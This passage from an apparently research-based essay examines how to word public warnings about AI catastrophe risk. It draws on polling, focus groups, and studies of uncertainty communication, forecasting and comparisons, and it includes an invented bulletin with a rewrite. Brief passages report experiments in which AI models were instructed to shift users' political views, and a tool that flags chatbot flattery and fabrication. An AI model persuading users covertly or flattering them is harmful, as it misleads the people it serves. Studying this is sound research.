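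Republicans are also getting mixed cues, since Senator Ted Cruz and Elon Musk both took the September warnings seriously. Democrats agree more, with 86% disapproving of Trump's AI policy, but part of that is surely disapproval of Trump himself. If he changed his mind and backed a slowdown, some Democrats might like the idea less.

Voters do not yet associate AI with one party. In an April poll, Fox News (2026) found that 51% thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. But the parties' supporters differed on the technology itself, with 53% of Republicans viewing it favorably and 61% of Democrats viewing it unfavorably. The parties started out closer together on climate change before dividing, so the lack of a clear favorite on AI is not much protection against a partisan split.

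### Conservatives and liberals in focus groups

The Engagious focus groups of July and August 2026 are the only AI message tests in this set that compared how conservatives and liberals responded to the same script. Engagious ran separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The July script relied on warnings from AI company leaders, and liberals found it fairly convincing while conservatives did not. If that difference holds nationally, such warnings could widen the gap between the two groups without any politician getting involved. That would also fit YouGov's finding that only liberals became more concerned about extinction after 2023, years in which company leaders gave many such warnings.

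The August script described a real incident instead, and it worked with both groups. Perhaps conservatives distrust AI executives but respond to an event like anyone else. Accounts of incidents may therefore divide people less than appeals to authority, although politicians can argue about what an incident means, as they do after storms and heat waves.

These tests are weak evidence. Focus groups usually have around ten people each, so one or two persuasive participants can change the result, and the participants weren't a random sample. Engagious was also looking for a story that would build support for safety rules, and it rewrote the script between rounds to make it more persuasive. It tested an opposing, optimistic script too and reported that its arguments were weak, but a firm working for the other side might have written a better one.

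Engagious found some agreement that would be worth checking in a proper survey. Participants supported six specific policies, including mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as a general idea but grudgingly accepted particular rules, as we would expect from Campbell and Kay's results. Liberals liked the rules but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them.

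The conservatives' main concern about a slowdown was China. Some of the men worried that if the United States restrained its own companies, nothing would restrain Chinese ones, which is also Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so opposing an American slowdown did not, at least for them, mean dismissing the warning.

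## How can a warning be worded so that people form accurate estimates?

People of any party need enough information from a warning to estimate a danger accurately. Officials often leave out essentials, such as what exactly might happen and by when. No published trial appears to have tested a complete AI warning written to help people make accurate estimates, so the best available advice combines studies of individual parts of warnings, most of them about unemployment figures, COVID-19 or floods.

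The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses food risks for the EU, had the same problem when it wrote rules for its staff. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, explain how to convey eight kinds of finding, from a conclusion with no stated uncertainty to a full probability distribution. They based some of the rules on judgment because they lacked evidence.

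### The event, the time frame and the condition

Readers learn little from a probability unless they know which event it refers to. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities, such as deception or cyberattack skills, would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years. Many readers would take "catastrophic" to mean mass death, but the survey's definition also included financial losses above $100 billion and very large harms to things such as democracy. An expert could therefore have given a high probability while thinking mainly of financial losses.

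Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Someone who mistook one event for the other would be off by a factor of at least 60. An official who uses "catastrophic" should therefore give the threshold in the same sentence.

The time frame matters too. According to *Flood exposure and poverty in 188 countries*, a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 10% chance of happening in a decade and a 50% chance in a 68-year lifetime. *Characters matter*, a study of flood messages, points out that the term "100-year flood" can understate the risk, because the probability grows with the length of the period. An agency could likewise describe a 0.3% yearly risk as about 3% over a decade (1 − 0.997^10). That calculation assumes a constant risk, which is unlikely for AI, so it is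 safer for the agency to forecast the risk over a stated period than to give a yearly rate that readers have to extend themselves.

Most AI forecasts depend on what governments and companies do. Saeri and colleagues asked for each probability twice, once assuming no additional AI safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
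|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

An agency that published only one of these columns would mislead people about what the experts think. But the researchers acknowledge that each expert may have imagined different safeguards, so readers can't tell which policies would lower the 21.5% to 12%.

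The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey that named specific safeguards. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

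A condition can also come true without readers noticing. The same experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. A conditional warning should include whether its condition has been met.

Even then, forecasters may not raise their estimates as they predicted. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey by the institute about a similar outbreak in 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate was still 0.3%, although AI had already passed the virology test. The survey had different participants, who may have thought the test unimportant, but the result is a reason for caution about conditional forecasts.

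### A number with a range

Numbers convey probabilities better than words such as "likely", but a single number doesn't show how unsure the forecasters are. Officials may fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website.

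In the first experiment, people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a best estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the best estimate with a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the combined effects from all four online experiments in standard deviations.

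| Compared with a best estimate alone | Adding a range | Adding a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range reduced trust in the number slightly and trust in its source essentially not at all. The vague sentence reduced trust much more, although it gave readers less information. The researchers suggest that people are less likely to see an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence when it includes precise figures.

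In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers of a real news story saw the unemployment rate written as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not significantly reduce trust. The word "estimated" had no significant effect on perceived certainty or trust, so an agency probably can't convey uncertainty with that word alone.

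When a warning gives a range, the best estimate is worth including too. In one of the online experiments, people trusted the figure for a fall in unemployment less when it was given as "between 17,000 and 215,000" than when it was given as 116,000. When they saw both, they trusted the figure about as much as when they saw 116,000 alone.

These numbers describe the recent past, but an AI warning is about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested numbers about both the past and the future during the COVID-19 pandemic, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26.

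In a second experiment, 2,309 Britons read about either current daily deaths or a forecast for the next week of 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Giving a range did not significantly reduce trust in either number. The researchers cite one contrary study, in which people who saw projected deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

Ranges for AI risks are far wider. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasters' answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Readers may not appreciate how wide that is, since Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling or halving a range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. It therefore helps to add a plain sentence such as "the forecasters disagreed widely". People's failure to notice the width may also be part of the reason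 ranges reduce trust only slightly.

People can also misread a range. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* describes studies in which people judged a risk to be greater when they saw a range instead of a single estimate, and some treated the upper limit as the most reliable figure. With the outbreak forecast, that would mean believing 1% instead of 0.3%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, across several studies, 25–49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Putting the best estimate first and explaining what the range covers should help, though these experiments did not test that combination on a danger like AI.

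Explaining a range matters because ranges can measure different things. Saeri and colleagues give an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around their panel's average of 21.5%, which shows how much that average might have changed with a different sample of experts. Individual experts can disagree by far more than that, and the true probability could be well outside the interval. A reader who sees the interval without an explanation may conclude that experts almost agree. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies.

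### Who made the estimate, and who disagrees

Parry and colleagues show why it is not enough for a warning to say "experts say." The institute asked 77 people to predict the results of a laboratory trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models from mid-2025.

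| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share who completed the three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |

Virologists know the most about laboratory work, but their predictions were the furthest off. That is a reason to tell readers what kind of people made a forecast and how well they have predicted similar things. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the result doesn't justify ignoring virologists.

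Readers also use information about who disagrees. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people rated their trust in a scientist who disputed another scientist's claim. Average trust was 5.52 if the dissenter had relevant expertise and 3.39 if not. It was 4.95 if the dissenter had no conflict of interest and 3.96 if they had one. Readers can't make these distinctions if a warning includes only the phrase "some experts disagree." The same details about the people who made the estimate are also useful, especially when a company assesses the danger of its own model.

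Forecasters should also be open about changing their minds. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 9 raised them and 30 gave the same answer. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* argues that governments didn't always explain candidly why their COVID-19 messages changed, and that people sometimes found them untruthful. If an agency published 0.3% one year and 0.2% the next without mentioning the trial, readers could easily suspect that someone had pressured it.

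Describing how good the evidence is also helps, even though it can weaken a message. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, people who read that the evidence for eye protection against COVID-19 was low quality trusted the information less, and were less likely to say they would wear eye protection, than people who read that it was high quality. But if officials leave out that the evidence is weak, people may act as though it were strong and so misunderstand the danger.

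### A fair comparison

On March 5, 2020, when the United States had 176 confirmed cases of COVID-19, economists gave 915 Americans one of two true statements about how deadly the disease was (Fetzer, Hensel and colleagues, 2020, *Coronavirus Perceptions and Economic Anxiety*). They told some participants that the death rate was "20 times higher than for the flu" and the others that it was "5 times lower than for SARS", a related disease that spread in 2003. Both statements came from the same estimate, and they are compatible because SARS was about 100 times as deadly as flu. If flu killed 0.1% of infected people and SARS killed 10%, the new disease killed 2%.

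People who saw the flu comparison rated the crisis as more severe, by 0.28 standard deviations for the world and 0.23 for the United States. They were also more worried about the economy and their own finances, by 0.16 standard deviations each. The effect on worry was small, but about as large as the gap in economic worry between Democrats and Republicans at the time.

Every participant saw a comparison with either flu or SARS, so we can't tell whether the flu comparison alarmed people, the SARS comparison reassured them, or both. Fetzer and colleagues also report effects on worry, but these don't show which comparison gave people a more accurate idea of the death rate. Before seeing any official figures, the median participant thought 5% of infected people would die, compared with the World Health Organization's estimate of 3.4%.

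In the same survey, some people learned that each infected person would pass the virus to about two others. Since 81% had guessed too high, this should have calmed them, and it did slightly reduce worry about their own finances, by 0.09 standard deviations. This slightly supports giving the number itself. Someone who reads only "20 times higher than for the flu" has to know how deadly flu is to work out the number.

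A fair warning states the absolute risk first, then compares it with one more likely danger and one less likely danger, measured over the same period and for the same kind of harm. The agency should choose these dangers by a rule it sets before seeing which sounds worse, and use them again in later warnings. Otherwise officials can pick flu to worry people and SARS to calm them.

Readers can't be relied on to notice when a message presents benefits and harms unfairly. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 763 people chose which of several vaccine messages they found most trustworthy. About 28% chose the one that gave both benefits and harms as absolute risks, and 29% chose one that gave only the relative benefit. Another 19% chose one that combined the relative benefit with absolute harms, which makes the benefits look larger.

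For AI, it is often best to compare a danger with and without the AI capability that the warning is about. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives 0.3% without the capability and 1.25% with it, for the same event in the same year, so the only difference is what AI can do. An official could call the event "four times as likely" or "about one percentage point more likely". Both are true, and showing the two original numbers lets readers see why. A comparison with nuclear war or a plane crash would also change the type of harm, the number of deaths and the quality of the evidence.

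### What readers and authorities can do

The last part of a warning covers what people can do about the danger. Two studies from 2026 tested warnings that ordinary people can act on, because the warnings concern everyday chatbot use.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to an AI model instructed to change their political views. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 topics in the second. Before the conversation, some people read a short warning that AI models can sound confident without being accurate, can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively.

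Without a warning, people moved about 8 points toward the AI's position on a scale of 0 to 100. The warnings cut this shift by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points. The reduction in points is less than 48% of 8 because the shift varied a lot between topics and the researchers averaged the two figures differently. Telling people which side the AI would argue for did not work significantly better than the general warning. General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

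This shows that a warning can make people resist a specific danger without turning them against AI in general, but not that their beliefs became more accurate. The AI argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, so people who resisted it may have ignored good arguments as well as misleading ones.

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested warnings during normal chatbot use. Their browser extension used a second AI model to check each chatbot response and flag problems such as overconfidence, flattery or likely fabrications. The 45 participants used chatbots for a week with the flags hidden, then for a week with them visible.

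In the second week, when the flags were visible, participants rated chatbots as correct slightly less often (3.87 compared with 4.07 on a five-point scale), but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed (3.20 compared with 3.27). Nearly everyone reported being more aware of possible harms, and 38 said they had become more cautious while still finding AI useful. Their behavior changed much less. They challenged or checked 10.8% of flagged responses when the flags were visible and 8.7% when they were hidden, and the difference was not statistically significant. The flags were hidden in the first week for everyone, and there was no control group, so other changes between the two weeks could explain any of these results.

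Some participants became more comfortable trusting responses that the tool did not flag. The tool's judgments matched the researchers' only 75% of the time on a test set, so the absence of a flag was weak evidence that a response was sound. Agencies could cause the same problem by warning about some AI models but not others, if people take the lack of a warning as approval.

Warnings about catastrophe differ from these in ways that probably matter. Someone who doubts a chatbot's medical advice can check it within minutes, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk that way, and an ordinary reader can do little to reduce the risk. Chatbot errors are also common enough for people to notice, while an AI catastrophe has never happened. Neither study had participants estimate a probability. A chatbot warning succeeds if it makes people wary, but becoming warier of an AI catastrophe may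 make someone's estimate more or less accurate.

A catastrophe warning can explain what governments and companies could do and how much it would help, instead of inventing something for readers to do. The 1.25% and 0.4% estimates are a good example, because readers can see that screening DNA orders and protecting AI models would remove most of the added risk.

### An invented bulletin and its rewrite

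Here is a bulletin from an invented government agency:

> Experts warn that advanced AI poses a serious risk of a catastrophic biological attack. Although there is considerable uncertainty, AI could make such an attack up to five times more likely. The public should remain vigilant.

An official could defend nearly every phrase in the warning. "Five times", for instance, could come from comparing the estimates of 0.3% and 1.5%, but a reader who sees only "five times" can't work out either probability.

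| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Experts" | Readers don't know who they are, or whether others disagree |
| "a serious risk" | It has no probability and no time frame |
| "catastrophic biological attack" | It has no threshold, and it leaves out accidents |
| "considerable uncertainty" | It is the kind of vague statement that costs trust without informing anyone |
| "up to five times more likely" | It has no starting figure, and the condition behind it is missing |
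| "remain vigilant" | It doesn't correspond to anything a reader could do |

The rewrite is also invented, but its figures come from the two Forecasting Research Institute surveys:

> People could cause a deadly disease outbreak, by accident or on purpose, and AI may make this easier. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters how likely it is that people will cause an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The middle estimate was 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000. They disagreed widely, with half giving answers between 0.005% (1 in 20,000) and 1% (1 in 100). A trial then found that AI models from mid-2025 did not clearly help beginners with laboratory work, and the middle estimate fell to 0.2%. Newer models may help more. In a separate survey, experts' middle estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic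 that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, and fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Governments and companies can introduce these safeguards. You do not need to do anything differently.

The first paragraph gives the event, the time frame and the people who made the estimate. The second gives the probability in two formats, the spread of opinion and the reason for the revision. The third replaces "five times more likely" with the original figures and their conditions. The last accurately describes who can act.

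The rewrite is several times as long as the original. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that compared a 289-word vaccine message with a balanced version of 542 words. People found the longer text slightly more effort to read but reported understanding it equally well. Most people will see only a headline, though, so the agency should write one that is accurate on its own, such as "Forecasters see a 3 in 1,000 chance of a deadly human-caused outbreak in 2028".

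The rewrite still involves some judgment calls. A threshold of a million deaths would have given a lower figure, and a forecast for the whole decade would have given a higher one. The agency reported the middle half of the answers, which leaves out the most and least worried forecasters. It used the earlier median in the headline, although the forecasters later lowered it. The estimate also covers outbreaks unrelated to AI, so a careless reader could still take 0.3% as the risk from AI alone. Above all, better wording can't correct the forecasts, which may be wrong.

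### A trial of the two bulletins

To test whether the rewrite works, researchers could first survey people about their party, trust in government agencies and estimate of the outbreak risk. Two weeks later, the researchers would randomly assign each person to read the original bulletin, the rewrite or an unrelated text that contains the same numbers. The delay should make people less likely to remember and repeat their first answers.

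After reading, everyone would estimate the chance of the outbreak in 2028. Half would answer as a percentage and half as "1 in X", because the format alone can change answers greatly. Everyone would also estimate what the forecasters had said, to distinguish people who misunderstood the forecast from those who disagreed with it.

The researchers would publish their benchmark in advance, perhaps the forecasters' revised median of 0.2%, and measure how far each estimate was from it in log-odds. Average estimates alone can mislead, as two imaginary readers show:

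| | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's estimate | 10% | 1% |
| Second reader's estimate | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average estimate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Average distance from 0.2%, in base-10 log-odds | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The bulletin moved both readers' estimates closer to the benchmark and raised the second reader's estimate a hundredfold. Someone who looked only at the average estimate would miss this and conclude that the bulletin had reassured people.

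Researchers could check whether readers of the rewrite had learned something or only copied its numbers by adding a question whose answer isn't in either bulletin but depends on the same information. For example, they could ask how many novices would succeed if Active Site repeated its trial with newer AI models. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. If someone runs that trial, researchers could see whose predictions were closest by comparing them with the result instead of an expert benchmark. With many such questions, they could measure calibration directly.

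The trial should also ask people how confident they are. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience became more worried and more confident, and people whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence. Gaining confidence may be reasonable after a good argument, but readers of the rewritten warning learn that forecasters disagree by a factor of 200, so they shouldn't become much surer of a particular number.

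The researchers would need a large sample. If distances from the benchmark have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the rewrite reduces the average distance by 0.2 more than the original does, they would need about 900 people per bulletin to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would need about four times as many to detect an equally large difference between how Democrats and Republicans responded.

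A final survey several weeks later would show whether any improvement lasted. The researchers would also have to check who had dropped out. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of people who received no warning dropped out after random assignment, compared with 11.6% of those who received the more specific warning. A long bulletin could drive away even more people, leaving only the most patient readers in the sample.

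The results by party and prior trust would show whose estimates the rewritten warning improved. If it helped only people who already trusted the agency, wording would not be the agency's main problem.

### Does accuracy cost persuasion?

If the rewritten warning produces more accurate estimates but the original wins more support for DNA screening, officials who think screening would save many lives might prefer the original. They might argue that campaigners and companies will use the most persuasive words they can find, and that an agency that answers with ranges and caveats will lose the argument.

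Kerr and colleagues' second experiment gives this objection some support. They randomly assigned 1,034 British adults to read one of two texts about plans for a nuclear power plant. One, based on government documents, argued for the plant. The other followed five recommendations for communicating evidence: inform without persuading, give both sides, state the uncertainties, describe the quality of the evidence and correct likely misconceptions. People who read the one-sided text supported the plant more, although they trusted the text slightly less (4.70 compared with 4.92 on a seven-point scale). The experiment had no group that read neither text, so we can't tell whether the one-sided text raised support or the balanced one lowered it.

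The vaccine experiment shows that the two goals don't always conflict. Nearly 2,000 unvaccinated Britons reported similar intentions to get vaccinated whether they read the balanced text or the one-sided one. In both experiments, people who were skeptical beforehand, the readers an agency finds hardest to reach, trusted the balanced text more. Only the most enthusiastic supporters of vaccines, about 14% of the sample, found the one-sided text slightly more trustworthy.

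Another reply is that officials can't know how much support a policy deserves without knowing how large the danger is. If they inflate the risk to win support for DNA screening, the public may also support far more costly measures that the real risk doesn't justify. Exaggeration is also hard to take back. The British government had the same difficulty with the opposite message, when it said beef was safe and turned out to be wrong.

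The reply is weaker in an emergency. The gains in trust in these experiments were small, and the researchers measured them only once, just after people had read the text. An agency that needed the public's support this week and would never have to address the public again might reasonably choose persuasion. Persuasion is much riskier for an agency that expects to publish warnings about AI for many years, with estimates that will go up and down.

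Kerr and colleagues point out that a message could include all the balanced information and still recommend a decision, though they did not test such a message. The invented agency could add a sentence to its rewrite: "We think this risk is large enough to justify screening DNA orders, but that is our judgment, not the forecasters'." A fourth group in the trial could read this version to test whether the recommendation increases support for screening without moving people's estimates away from the benchmark.
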